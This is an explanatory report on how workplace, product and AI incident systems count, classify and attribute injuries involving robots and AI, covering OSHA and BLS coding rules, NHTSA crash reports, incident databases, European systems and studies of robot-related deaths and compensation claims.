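# How accidents involving AI are counted, classified and reported in workplace, product and AI incident systems

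## What a reporting system counts and how it assigns a cause

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system plays a part in an injury, the event may be recorded in an employer's injury log, a hospital sample, a regulator's file on a medical device or a car, a recall notice or a database built from news stories, or it may not be recorded at all. An event counts as an AI incident when someone says that an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and some definitions also include events that nearly caused harm. Before AI can be recorded as a cause, someone has to notice the AI system, judge that it played a part and write that down. Recording something as a cause is called attribution, and record systems do this in quite different ways.

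### The records and who files them

Employers keep workplace injury logs, which in the United States follow rules from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Coders at a sample of US hospitals read emergency department charts and record which consumer product was involved in each injury. Companies that make or sell consumer products report dangerous ones to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). A report can lead to a recall, which means correcting or removing a product already on sale. The correction is sometimes just a software update. Device makers and hospitals send the Food and Drug Administration adverse event reports about medical devices that malfunctioned or may have contributed to harm. Makers and operators of automated vehicles file crash reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Entries in the public AI incident databases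 come from volunteers and news-scanning software. Newer laws, including the European Union's AI Act, require providers of some AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. Official investigators write full reports on a small number of individual accidents.

Most of the people who must file by law work for the company whose workplace or product is in question.

### Automation, robots, software and AI

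Automation is any arrangement in which a machine does a task without a person directing each step, such as a thermostat. Software is the set of instructions a computer runs. A robot is a physical machine. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) compiles its statistics using the international standard's definition of a robot, a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy to perform locomotion, manipulation or positioning", which does not mention AI. The draft robotics vocabulary from ISO (2025), the international standards body, explains autonomy as performing intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. A machine can do this without having learned anything. The same draft lists leading a robot's arm by hand through a series of positions as one way to program it. According to *Taxonomy and Standards in Robotics* (Haidegger, 2021), a robot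 may follow a program set in advance, obey a remote operator or compute its own decisions.

Definitions of AI usually start from the one by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which the AI Act follows closely. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers, from its input, how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) use this capability to infer to distinguish AI from other systems, and exclude those that only execute rules written by people. A spam filter trained on labelled emails and a robot arm that learned to grasp by trial and error count as AI, but a spreadsheet and a database query do not.

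Whether a system learns from data does not determine whether the Commission counts it as AI. The Commission includes an expert system that encodes doctors' knowledge, but excludes a learned model that predicts satellite network traffic, because the model merely speeds up an established kind of optimisation. It also excludes a chess program that searches ahead through possible moves and scores positions by a formula. Yet the OECD's *What is AI?* uses Deep Blue, an IBM chess machine that worked in much that way, to illustrate AI built from human-supplied knowledge. The OECD concedes that there is "no clear red line", so a supervisor filling in an accident form can hardly be expected to decide whether a borderline system is AI.

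A count of robot injuries is therefore a rough stand-in for a count of AI injuries. Naden (2026), in *AI robots in industrial automation*, reports that nearly 4.7 million industrial robots are at work and that AI is now being added to them. A robot count includes machines without AI, like a welding arm that repeats a taught path, but omits AI without a moving body, such as a program that misreads a scan or a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. As manufacturers keep adding AI to robots, injuries involving AI could rise while the total number of robot injuries stays flat.

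### What makes an event count

A case definition is the list of conditions an event must meet before it counts. Under OSHA's *Forms for Recording Work-Related Injuries and Illnesses*, employers must log a work-related injury if it leads to death, loss of consciousness, days away from work, restricted work, a job transfer, or medical treatment beyond first aid. Some other conditions, such as fractures, also count. If a robot gripper cuts a worker's hand, her employer logs the cut if it keeps her off work the next day, but not if she needs only a butterfly bandage and carries on working.

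A reporting trigger is the condition that obliges or prompts someone to send a report, and it can be narrower than the case definition. Employers must notify OSHA of a death, an in-patient hospitalisation, an amputation or the loss of an eye. If a robot's gripper breaks a worker's finger, the employer must record the injury in the log but need not notify OSHA unless the worker is admitted to hospital. A firm with ten or fewer employees normally keeps no log but must still report the severe cases.

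Exposure is "the opportunity for harm to occur", in the words of *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), and can be measured in hours worked, miles driven or patients scanned. In a worked example, the paper estimates that US users had about 2.4 million conversations in 2024, and about 4 million in 2025, in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm or failed to discourage them. Conversations in which users sought support on those subjects grew from about 4 million to about 12 million, so total harm rose while harm per conversation fell. A count of the harmful conversations alone would have shown only the rise. The figures are rough because they apply OpenAI's published rates for ChatGPT to every chatbot.

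A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a warehouse robot crossing a spot that a worker left a second earlier. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, treats near misses as a valuable source of learning, but not every reporting system counts them. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection that relies on volunteers, accepts "near harm" events, while the OECD and the AI Act define incidents by harm that has happened. The paper also notes that mature high-risk industries routinely watch for near misses, and that nothing comparable is in wide use for AI.

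Record keepers also have to decide what counts as one incident. If the same fault recurs, or one model harms many people, the total depends on how they divide the events into incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem. For the chatbot question, Mengesha and colleagues found 12 matching AIID entries for 2025. They estimated that these entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all of them in two entries that described a pattern across many users or chatbots.

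### Four tests for assigning a cause

Four rules of attribution account for most of what the records contain. They have no official names, so plain descriptive labels have to do.

Under the contact test, the record names the object that physically harmed the person. For example, Question 17 on the OSHA incident form is about what object or substance directly harmed the employee, and "concrete floor" is one of the sample answers. Coders who turn such reports into statistics use rules like the *Coding Selection Rules* from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). These separate the "source" of an injury from a "secondary source" that contributed to it. If a box falls from a forklift onto a worker, the box is the source and the forklift is the secondary source. If the box hits the worker while still on the forks, the forklift is the source. Software is never recorded as the source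 under this test because it cannot physically touch anyone.

Under the in-use test, an event counts if the AI system was operating at or near the time, whatever the cause. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* works this way. The companies it names must report a crash if the automated driving system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of it and the damage or injury passed a set threshold. This can include a crash in which another car hits a driverless taxi from behind at a red light. Companies can file quickly because nobody has to settle the cause first, and the agency wants early warning of possible defects. But the resulting count does not separate out the crashes the system caused. NHTSA also does not require companies to state their fleet size or mileage, so readers cannot tell from the raw totals which company's cars crash more often per mile.

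The contribution test counts an event if the AI system directly or indirectly led to the harm, wording that Sidhu and colleagues quote from both the OECD and the AI Act. This covers much more than contact, and can include a case where a diagnostic program's wrong answer sent a patient home. But "indirectly" has no obvious limit, so two careful people can disagree about the same case. The AIID's wording is even looser, requiring only that an AI system be "implicated" in an "alleged" harm.

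The defect test counts an event if the product turns out to be faulty or unsafe. Businesses must immediately tell the CPSC about a defective product that could create a substantial risk of injury, or a product that creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The first condition can be met even if nobody has been hurt. The CPSC says many of the reports it receives require no corrective action, because its staff conclude that the defect does not create a substantial hazard.

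A reporting system can use different tests of cause at different steps. Employers record an injury in the OSHA log if something in the work environment "caused or contributed to" it. In Question 17 of OSHA's Form 301, they then identify the object by its contact with the worker.

### One accident under all four tests

Suppose a delivery robot swerves and knocks over a mail carrier at work, who breaks her wrist on the pavement. Workplace rules apply, and the natural answer to question 17 is "pavement". A coder could classify the event in two ways, neither of which records anything about AI. A coder who treats it as a fall makes the pavement the source and the robot the secondary source. But the CDC rules rank transport incidents above falls, so a coder who regards the robot as a vehicle that struck a pedestrian would make the robot the source.

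The other three answers depend on why the robot swerved. The table applies NHTSA's rules and consumer product rules to the robot, although a company's delivery robot is not the kind of road vehicle NHTSA's order covers and is probably not a consumer product.

| Why the robot swerved | Contact test (form answer) | In-use test | Contribution test | Defect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its vision model took a shadow for an obstacle | Pavement | Counts | Counts | Counts, if the flaw makes the robot unsafe |
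| A remote operator, in full control for the past minute, steered badly | Pavement | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| A wheel bearing seized while the robot drove itself | Pavement | Counts | Does not count | Counts |
| It dodged a child who ran out, as its designers intended | Pavement | Counts | Counts | Probably does not count |

The seized bearing counts as an automated-system event under the in-use test, but anyone who opens up the robot would call it a mechanical failure. When the robot dodged the child, nothing was wrong with the machine, but the AI system's decision led to the broken wrist. The OECD definition covers this case because it includes the "use" of an AI system as well as its malfunction. A researcher who searches the answers to question 17 for "robot" would find none of the four cases. They can be found only through the narrative, the free-text description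 of what happened, and only if its writer mentioned the robot.

### Six filters between a harm and a public record

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public AI incident database as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. Any of these could keep the version of the accident with the misread shadow out of the database.

To be counted as an AI accident, a harm must be detected, attributed to an AI failure and entered in a record that survives. Suppose a robot's vision model misreads a shadow, the robot swerves, and a mail carrier falls and fractures a bone. If she takes the pain for a sprain and never sees a doctor, the fracture goes undetected. If she does see a doctor, the clinic writes "fell on pavement", because she saw the robot swerve but nobody on the street could see that its vision model had misread a shadow. The video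 record is lost if the operator's system overwrites it after a week and nobody has saved a copy.

The record may never be disclosed to anyone who will report it, perhaps because the operator settles with the carrier on condition that neither side talks. Reports to a regulator can also remain undisclosed to the public, because confidentiality requirements generally restrict the CPSC from publishing lists of the product reports that companies send it.

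Someone then has to submit the story to the database. A local paper may run it without any AIID contributor seeing it, and there are few contributors. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named people. Finally, the event has to fall within the database's own definition of its scope. An editor might decide that the robot ran on fixed rules and so was not AI. If the carrier had jumped clear, a database that requires actual harm would leave the event out.

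Mandatory systems screen incidents for scope earlier. The company decides whether an incident meets the legal definition before it files a report, so outsiders never see the incidents it excludes.

The losses compound, so if half the events reaching each filter passed it, fewer than two in a hundred would pass them all. Some kinds of event are also more likely to get through than others. A US chatbot's shocking output that goes viral is likely to get through, as is a fatal automated-car crash that a regulator investigates. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a case at the other extreme, in which a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people in certain postcodes. No single claimant can afford to pursue it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone identifying the pattern.

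## How workplace injuries are recorded and coded

In an invented case set in March 2025, a picker in a large Ohio warehouse is taking goods from a shelf when a mobile robot carrying a plastic tote turns into her aisle. The robot's navigation software has planned a route too close to her, and the robot hits her left ankle. An X-ray shows bruising but no break. She stays at home for five days and then returns to her normal job. The steps that follow are those a real injury of this kind would go through in the United States.

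### The employer's log

Her employer must log the injury because she missed work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' guide to its yearly injury survey, *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, gives the rules for counting the days. Employers count calendar days, including days when the worker was not due to come in, but leave out the day of the accident. If she had come back to a seated packing job instead of picking, her days in that job would have counted as restricted work.

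Employers fill in three OSHA forms. Form 300 is a log with one line per case, Form 301 is a fuller report on a single case, and Form 300A gives the year's total cases and hours worked. The free-text answers on Form 301 describe what the employee was doing just before the incident, what happened, what the injury was, and (in Question 17) what object or substance directly harmed the employee. OSHA's *ITA Case Detail Data Dictionary* (2026) lists the fields the agency publishes from the case forms.

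None of the forms has a box for a machine's maker, its software, or whether a person or a program was steering it. The picker's supervisor might write "robot struck left ankle" and give "robot" as the object that caused the injury. Another supervisor might just as accurately write "cart" or the vendor's name for the product. Neither is likely to know that the route planner left too little room, and the form can be complete without that information.

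### Five codes for one bruise

Free text is hard to count, so coders translate it into numbers from the Occupational Injury and Illness Classification System. The bureau has used computer programs for part of its coding since the 2014 data, and state and regional staff check the results. Each case gets five codes: the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event (how the injury came about), the source and the secondary source. In the bureau's example, a stamping machine catches a factory worker's clothing and she loses a finger. The nature is amputation, the part is a finger, the event is being caught in running machinery, the source is the stamping machine and the secondary source is the clothing.

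The nature of the picker's injury and the body part are easy to code. The other three codes depend on physical details that have little to do with why the robot was in the way. The table applies the CDC rules for version 2.01 of the classification to several ways the robot could have hurt her.

| What happened in the aisle | Event | Source | Secondary source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot hit her, and the coder regards it as a vehicle | Transportation incident | Robot | None |
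| The robot hit her, and the coder regards it as a machine | Contact with objects or equipment | Robot | None |
| She stepped back from the robot and fell | Fall on the same level | Floor | Robot |
| She tripped over the robot, stayed on her feet and strained her ankle | Trip without a fall | Her own bodily motion | Robot |
| The tote slid off the robot onto her foot | Contact with objects or equipment | Tote | Robot |

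The table uses "robot" as shorthand. Version 2.01 has no separate code for robots, so a coder has to record one as some kind of machine or vehicle. Forklifts do have their own category, so the National Safety Council, a US safety organisation, can report that they were the source of 84 deaths in 2024, and of 25,110 cases with lost or restricted days in 2023 and 2024. That category also includes powered platform trucks, and a coder could reasonably put a low robot that carries totes there. The picker's injury would then be counted as a forklift injury.

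No row lists the navigation software, because even a secondary source has to be an object, substance or person. The secondary source field is therefore empty in the first two rows, even though the software's route-planning mistake caused the collision. When several objects could be the secondary source, coders prefer powered ones to unpowered ones and active ones to passive ones.

In cases of violence, the rules list the attacker before the weapon. When a robber shoots a shop assistant, coders record the robber as the source and the handgun as the secondary source. A similar rule for machines might list the control software, or the company running it, before the robot. Version 2.01 has no such rule, and coders could seldom apply one because the forms employers fill in have no place for software.

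### OSHA's public case file

Workplaces with 100 or more employees in listed industries must also send Forms 300 and 301 to OSHA each year. Many smaller ones submit only the totals on Form 300A. For 2024, OSHA received totals covering 1,478,310 cases but individual reports on only 688,575 of them, or 47 percent. About 8 percent of those reports came from general warehousing and storage, so the picker's industry is well represented. If the robot had hit someone in a 60-person warehouse, the injury would normally have reached OSHA only as part of the warehouse's totals, without a description.

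OSHA uses AI and some manual review to remove identifying details from employers' injury narratives, then publishes them. The public file had no injury codes until OSHA added them to the 2023 data, according to the National Demolition Association's *OSHA Releases 2023 Injury and Illness Data with Standardized Codes* (December 2025). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' autocoder, a machine-learning program, assigns the codes from the employer's text, using version 2.01 of the coding system.

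OSHA publishes only the first two digits of codes that can have up to four. The press in the bureau's example has the full code 3560 but would appear in OSHA's file as 35, a group it shares with other machines. Some fields are blank because the autocoder assigns only the 203 of 289 two-digit codes that have more detailed codes under them.

Anyone looking for incidents involving robots has to search the file's narratives, as OSHA did to find 550 in manufacturing in 2024. The narratives sometimes mention programmed behaviour that no code would show. In one report, a worker clearing an alarm lost his balance and steadied himself on a robot's track. The robot then "returned home" and severed his thumb. The employer noted that workers had not followed the procedure for cutting the power, but did not explain what prompted the robot to move.

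### The survey, the fatal census and the severe injury reports

The national statistics come from a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of about 230,000 workplaces, not from OSHA's file. The Bureau scales the answers up into national estimates. OSHA does not see the responses and cannot use them for enforcement. The picker's injury counts toward the estimates only if her warehouse is in the sample, in which case it also represents other injuries like it.

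Deaths are recorded separately, in the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries. The most serious non-fatal injuries also go directly to OSHA as severe injury reports. The survey figure in the table is from the November edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026). The count of deaths is from EHS Today's *Fatal Occupational Injuries Decline Second Year in Row* (2026). The severe injury figures are from *OSHA Releases Severe Occupational Injury Report Statistics for 2024* (2026), a notice from AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists.

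| | Employer survey | Fatal census | Severe injury reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets in | Non-fatal injuries and illnesses in employers' logs | Deaths from work injuries | Hospital admissions, amputations and lost eyes |
| Who is covered | Most employees, but not federal workers or the self-employed | Employees and the self-employed, including federal workers | Workers under federal OSHA enforcement, about half the total |
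| How it is compiled | Sample, scaled up | Several documents for each death | A report from the employer |
| Latest count | 2.4 million in private industry (2025) | 5,070 (2024) | 9,034 (2024) |

The survey counts many injuries without recording how they happened. Employers describe the circumstances only if the worker lost days or had to change or restrict her work. In 2025, by the bureau's figures, 842,500 cases involved days away and another 558,300 involved only a job transfer or restriction. The remaining cases, about a million or 42 percent of the total, have no code for event or source. If a robot gashes a worker's hand and she gets stitches and returns the next morning, her injury falls in this group. OSHA's case file does include such injuries, so it can be the better source for minor harm.

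The survey also leaves out private households, farms with ten or fewer employees and the US Postal Service. If the mail carrier the delivery robot knocked over worked for the Postal Service, the survey would not count her injury.

Workplace deaths are documented much more fully than nonfatal injuries. Staff on the census of fatal injuries use death certificates, workers' compensation reports and news stories, among other records. They reviewed over 25,500 documents for 2024, or about five per death, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical notes*. Such records gave Larry Layne, of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, enough text to find robot deaths by keyword in the census's restricted files.

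The picker's injury does not lead to a severe injury report because she was not admitted to hospital. Of the 9,034 injuries that employers reported this way in 2024, 7,327 led to hospital admission, 2,426 were amputations and two involved the loss of an eye, with some injuries in more than one group. The federal count would also exclude an amputation in a Californian warehouse, because California enforces workplace safety under its own state plan.

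The survey measures exposure in hours worked, so the bureau can calculate injury rates. It divides the number of cases by the hours and multiplies by 200,000, roughly the number of hours 100 full-time employees work in a year. Warehousing had 4.4 injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2025, twice the rate for private industry as a whole. At that rate, a warehouse with 500 full-time workers would have 22 injuries a year. But the survey doesn't separate hours worked near robots from other hours, so its figures can't be used to calculate an injury rate for work near robots.

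### What version 3 changed

The Bureau of Labor Statistics replaced version 2.01 of the Occupational Injury and Illness Classification System (OIICS) with version 3.01, starting with reference year 2023. Its *Occupational Safety and Health Changes to OIICS, NAICS and SOC* describes the change as a break in series, so a rise or fall in a category between 2022 and 2023 may be due only to the new codes.

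The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Request for Comment*, issued with the completed draft of version 3 in 2020, gives drones and self-driving vehicles as examples of technologies for which the Bureau added codes. It does not mention robots. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Number of nonfatal occupational injuries and illnesses involving days away from work* uses version 3 for 2023 and 2024. It attributes 20,840 cases to machinery and 6,180 to trucks, and has no line for robots or self-driving vehicles. Because the table prints only selected categories, version 3 could still have a finer code for robots under "machinery", but these sources do not settle whether it does.

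The new event categories may make it easier to classify a mobile robot. A Bureau of Labor Statistics table of Michigan deaths lists workers struck by a "rolling powered vehicle or machinery" under contact incidents. That category covers the warehouse robot whether the coder considers it a vehicle or a machine. Under version 2.01, that choice could have moved the picker's case from one major group to another. The contact group is much larger than the transportation group, with 860,050 cases involving lost or restricted days against 121,330 for 2023 and 2024, according to the bureau's January 2026 release.

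The picker's accident could be coded under both versions. OSHA's 2025 file will use two-digit codes from version 2.01, and the complete file is due by January 2027. If the survey sampled her employer, the bureau will code the same injury under version 3. The bureau publishes case details every two years, so hers would appear in the 2025–2026 release, due in 2027.

### Britain and the European Union

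In Britain the regulator would probably never hear of the picker's accident, because she was off work for only five days. The Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 2013 (RIDDOR) require employers to report deaths, specified injuries such as amputations and most fractures, and accidents that leave a worker unable to do her normal job for more than seven days in a row. Employers must also record any accident that incapacitates a worker for more than three days, but that record stays with the company. If the robot had broken her ankle, the employer would have had to report the accident however soon she returned.

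RIDDOR covers some near misses, which the American log leaves out. Employers must report listed "dangerous occurrences", such as the collapse of lifting equipment, even if nobody is hurt. A mobile robot narrowly missing a picker is not on the list. When a robot hits someone, the British statistics have the same problem as version 2.01, because they have separate categories for being hit by a moving vehicle and for contact with moving machinery.

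The picker's injury would count in the European Statistics on Accidents at Work (ESAW), which the EU's statistical office compiles from national data on accidents causing more than three days' absence. Besides the contact that caused the injury and the object involved, ESAW has codes for the "deviation", meaning the last departure from normal before the accident, and for the object linked to that deviation. If the picker stepped back from the robot and fell, the floor would be the object of contact. The deviation might be a loss of control over handling equipment, with the robot as its object. An American coder can also name the robot, as the secondary source, but has no separate code for what it did wrong. ESAW still links the deviation to a physical object, so the most it can identify is the robot.

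### When software sets the pace

Software can injure people without controlling a machine. Some warehouses use programs to assign tasks, time them and set targets, which is called algorithmic management. If a warehouse worker's handheld scanner sets a limit of a few seconds to reach each item, she may, without being hit by anything, develop tendonitis in her wrist after several months.

Under the CDC rules for version 2.01, the source of a repetitive-motion injury is the worker's own bodily motion. Equipment can be the secondary source, such as the knife used by a meat cutter with tendonitis. A coder might list the picker's scanner as the secondary source if her employer mentioned it, but there is no code for the target on its screen. If the target made her hurry and she slipped and fell, the coder would record the event as a fall and the source as the floor.

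Version 3 has an event category called "repetitive microtasks". The California Department of Industrial Relations attributes 20,220 cases in 2023 and 2024 to it. The category describes the worker's movement but does not record whether software or a supervisor set the pace. It belongs to the group of overexertion, repetitive motion and bodily conditions, which accounted for nearly a third of all US cases with lost or restricted days in those years. Some of these injuries must come from work paced by software, but the codes cannot be used to estimate how many.

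Strain that builds up slowly may also go unrecorded for a long time. Under the survey's definitions, a worker who does her usual tasks but gets less done is not on restricted work. The picker's sore wrist could slow her down for weeks before she needed treatment or time off. The scanner's data would show the slowdown long before anyone had to record an injury.

The survey excludes self-employed people, although the fatal census includes them. If a delivery app treats its couriers as self-employed and one of them crashes because he was rushing to meet its deadlines, these statistics include the crash only if he dies.

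RIDDOR treats tendonitis of the hand or forearm as a reportable disease if a doctor diagnoses it and the job involves physically demanding, repetitive movements. The employer would have to report the picker's wrist injury if her work met that description, regardless of who or what set the pace. ESAW counts only accidents, which it defines as discrete occurrences, so it does not cover an injury that develops over months of strain.

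Psychological harm is harder to record than physical injury. OSHA's recordkeeping rule treats a mental illness as work-related only if the worker volunteers an opinion from a suitably qualified health professional that it is. The case must also meet the usual conditions, such as days away from work, and is logged under "all other illnesses". RIDDOR defines an accident by physical injury and does not list stress among its diseases. ESAW's definition of an accident includes mental harm, so it could cover a worker who took a week off in shock after a robot crushed a colleague. It would exclude a picker who became ill with anxiety after a year of automated warnings about her speed, because no single event caused her illness. OSHA's rule could cover her, but only if she gave her employer a professional's opinion that the illness was work-related.

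## Studies that look for robots and automation in workplace injury data

The injury codes seldom identify a robot and have no category for software, so some researchers search the narratives for words like "robot" and count the accidents they find. Others compare injury or sickness rates between workplaces, firms or regions with more and less automation. The two methods can give very different results. A search of US death records found fewer than two deaths involving robots a year, while a comparison of US states estimated that robots cause about 42 extra deaths a year.

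### Robot deaths in the fatal census

In *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched the narratives of the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries for about a dozen terms, including "robot", "driverless", "laser guided" and "exoskeleton", then read each hit to check that a robot was involved in the death. A death would count if a robot arm knocked a worker into a second machine that killed him, or if he fell from a height while servicing a robot, but not if the narrative mentioned robots only as part of his usual duties. Forty-one deaths met this criterion, which is much looser than the contact test. The word "robot" appears in 36 of their narratives.

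Nobody could have found these deaths from the codes. After Layne converted the older cases to version 2.01, the source was coded as a machine in 29 of the 41 deaths, a vehicle in seven and something else in five. The largest detailed group, with nine deaths, was product assembly machinery, which also includes machines other than robots.

At least 24 of the 41 deaths (59 percent) happened during maintenance. The narratives describe the task in 17 of these cases, and in 12 of those 17 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. In at least 32 of all the deaths, the robot hit or crushed the worker while moving under its own power. A robot can kill someone this way while operating as programmed. In a case that the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) investigated in 1984, a worker entered the cell of a die-casting robot without shutting off the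 power, and the arm struck and killed the worker.

The true share of maintenance deaths is probably higher. Maintenance appears in 42 percent of narratives from 1992 to 2004 and 73 percent of those from 2005 to 2017, and census staff had much more room to write from 2011. Layne also thinks 41 is an undercount, because the search left out some useful words, such as "manipulator", and could not use brand names, which the census removes.

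The number of deaths hardly changed over time, with seven to nine in each five- or six-year period. Yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000 between 1993 and 2017. Robots may have become safer, but this can't be confirmed without figures for how many people in the United States worked near them.

### Why NIOSH's count fell from 61 to 41

When NIOSH opened a robotics research centre in 2017, it reported 61 robot-related deaths for 1992 to 2015 (Occupational Health & Safety, *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center*, 2017). ISHN's *NIOSH announces new robotics research center* (2017) confirms that the figure came from the same fatal census. Layne, who also worked at NIOSH, found 20 fewer deaths despite covering two more years.

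Layne's paper does not mention the earlier figure, so the reason for the difference can only be inferred. The most likely reason is the manual check. Keyword searches pick up many deaths in which a robot played no part, and OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for "robot" include a 2023 case titled "Employee Dies Of Natural Causes". If the 2017 count included unchecked hits, checking them could easily have cut it by a third. A broader definition of a robot in 2017 would also have made the earlier count higher. NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* now gives 41, which is the better number to cite because Layne published the method behind it.

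### Severe injuries and compensation claims

Deaths are a small part of the harm robots cause at work. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) identified 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that employers sent to OSHA from 2015 to 2022, or about ten a year among thousands of reports. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents, mainly amputating fingers and fracturing heads and torsos. Mobile robots caused the other 23 and mostly broke legs and feet, probably because they run into people at floor level. Sanders and colleagues read the report narratives for tasks, triggers and contributing factors, and called for future narratives to be more structured and detailed.

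A much larger collection comes from Ohio, where a state agency insures about two-thirds of workers against injury. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched the agency's claims for a long list of terms, including misspellings such as "robto" and parts such as "servo motor". The search found 2,399 claims. Three reviewers independently rated each one on a five-point scale from definitely robot-related to definitely not, and discussed the uncertain ones. They kept 1,076, or 45 percent.

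About 85 percent of these claims involved seven or fewer days off work. The Ohio picker who missed five days with a bruised ankle would be in this group if the state agency insured her employer. Such injuries rarely qualify for a severe injury report, which helps explain why one state's claims so far outnumber the severe accidents.

The study uses "robot-related" broadly. Only 58 percent of the claims involved contact with an object or equipment. Another 21 percent were for overexertion, including back injuries from lifting robot parts or loading a robot. The robot had no power in at least 202 claims. The claims cost $8.3 million in total, about half of it for six workers whose injuries left them permanently unable to work.

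Only four claims came from transport, warehousing and utilities combined. That is weak evidence that warehouse robots were safe, because very large employers tend to insure themselves, which keeps their claims out of the data.

The yearly number of claims fell by 51 percent over the two decades. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may partly explain the fall. But they lacked reliable employee counts and could not calculate claim rates, so a shrinking workforce at the insured factories could also explain it.

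### How many of these accidents could have involved AI

Neither Layne nor Suresh and colleagues recorded whether a robot used AI, and according to the Ohio paper, Sanders and colleagues did not examine robot types in detail. The number of confirmed AI cases is therefore zero, but the narratives contain too little detail to show how many of the robots used AI. In 55 percent of the Ohio claims, the reviewers could not tell whether the robot was inside a safety cage, so they had little chance of learning how its software worked.

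The number of injuries involving mobile robots gives a rough upper estimate of how many involved AI, since a robot that finds its own way around people is more likely to use AI than an arm that repeats a taught path.

| | Layne | Sanders and colleagues | Suresh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records searched | US deaths, 1992–2017 | US severe injury reports, 2015–2022 | Ohio compensation claims, 2001–2020 |
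| Robot cases | 41 deaths | 77 accidents | 1,076 claims |
| Mobile robots | 7 (17%) | 23 (30%) | 64 (6%) |

Most of these mobile robots could still have run on fixed rules. A laser-guided vehicle doesn't need to infer anything, in the European Commission's sense, to follow a set route and stop when a sensor detects an obstacle. One such vehicle, a laser-guided forklift, crushed a worker who was clearing debris from it. The Ohio reviewers put 34 claims in a category for robots that worked on their own, but its label, "autonomous/automatic", could cover both a welding cell on a fixed program and a cart with a learned vision model.

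The opposite error is also possible, because a stationary arm may use a learned model to recognise parts. That was probably uncommon in the years these studies cover, and Layne judged that most of the deaths involved traditional industrial robots. A fair guess is that AI could have contributed to at most a handful of the deaths and a few dozen of the Ohio claims. The severe injury reports are the most recent of the three sets and have the largest share of mobile robots, so they are the best place to look for more cases that may involve AI.

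### Language models as coders

Reading thousands of narratives takes people a long time, and language models can do it cheaply. *Automated Classification of Occupational Accident Texts Using Large Language Models* (2026), a Japanese pilot study, tested four OpenAI models on 2,619 reports of workers who fell on level ground. The researchers gave the models no special training for the task and compared their answers with a physical therapist's. A physician had reviewed the therapist's harder cases.

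The best models agreed with the experts 82 to 92 percent of the time on questions such as whether the fall happened indoors and which body part the worker injured. The models did worse at identifying the "causal agent", the thing that made the worker fall. Their accuracy on this question ranged from 37.1 percent for the oldest model to 72.8 percent for o4-mini, the only one of the four built to reason before answering. The possible answers were water, oil, snow or ice, a step, another obstacle, "other" and "unknown", and the models often confused the last three. A robot that tripped someone would belong under "another obstacle", so a search for robot accidents would depend on the question the models answered least accurately.

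These results probably understate what today's models can do, since all four date from 2024 or 2025. Vague categories also caused some of the disagreement, and the experts could sometimes consult details, such as the type of business, that the models did not have. Human coding is imperfect too. The Japanese paper cites a review of 567 accident investigation reports, which found that investigators had properly coded the eight most important European accident variables only about a quarter of the time. The most expensive model took about 90 minutes and cost $11, while the experts needed at least 43 hours.

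Costantino and Sabetta (2025), in *Large Language Models for topic analysis*, applied language models to OSHA's narratives of robot accidents. Their method sorted the narratives into six topics, and maintenance was a major theme, as it was in the deaths Layne studied. Grouping accidents by theme is easier than coding each one correctly, so their result does not show how reliably a model would identify the cause of a particular accident.

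The main problem is that neither people nor models can identify a software fault from an injury report if the supervisor did not record it, so better models will not solve it.

### Comparing workplaces with and without robots

Statistical comparisons avoid this problem because nobody has to attribute a particular injury to a machine. Suppose 1,000 pickers in warehouses without robots report 50 strains a year, and 1,000 pickers in warehouses with robots report 80. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the robots account for about 30 of the strains. All 80 reports might describe a worker who hurt her back reaching for a box, so an investigator reading them couldn't tell which 30 the robots accounted for.

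The main weakness of this comparison is the assumption that the warehouses are otherwise alike. Warehouses with robots may also be newer, busier or run by different managers, and researchers have to rule out such differences before they can attribute higher or lower injury rates to the robots. The method they use to try to do this is called the identification strategy.

In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood (2023) studied yearly injury records from 141 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. Warehouses with robots had 40 percent fewer severe injuries, meaning those that made a worker miss days of work, but 77 percent more non-severe ones. These percentages imply that total injuries fall only if severe injuries made up more than about two-thirds of the injuries at a warehouse before the robots arrived.

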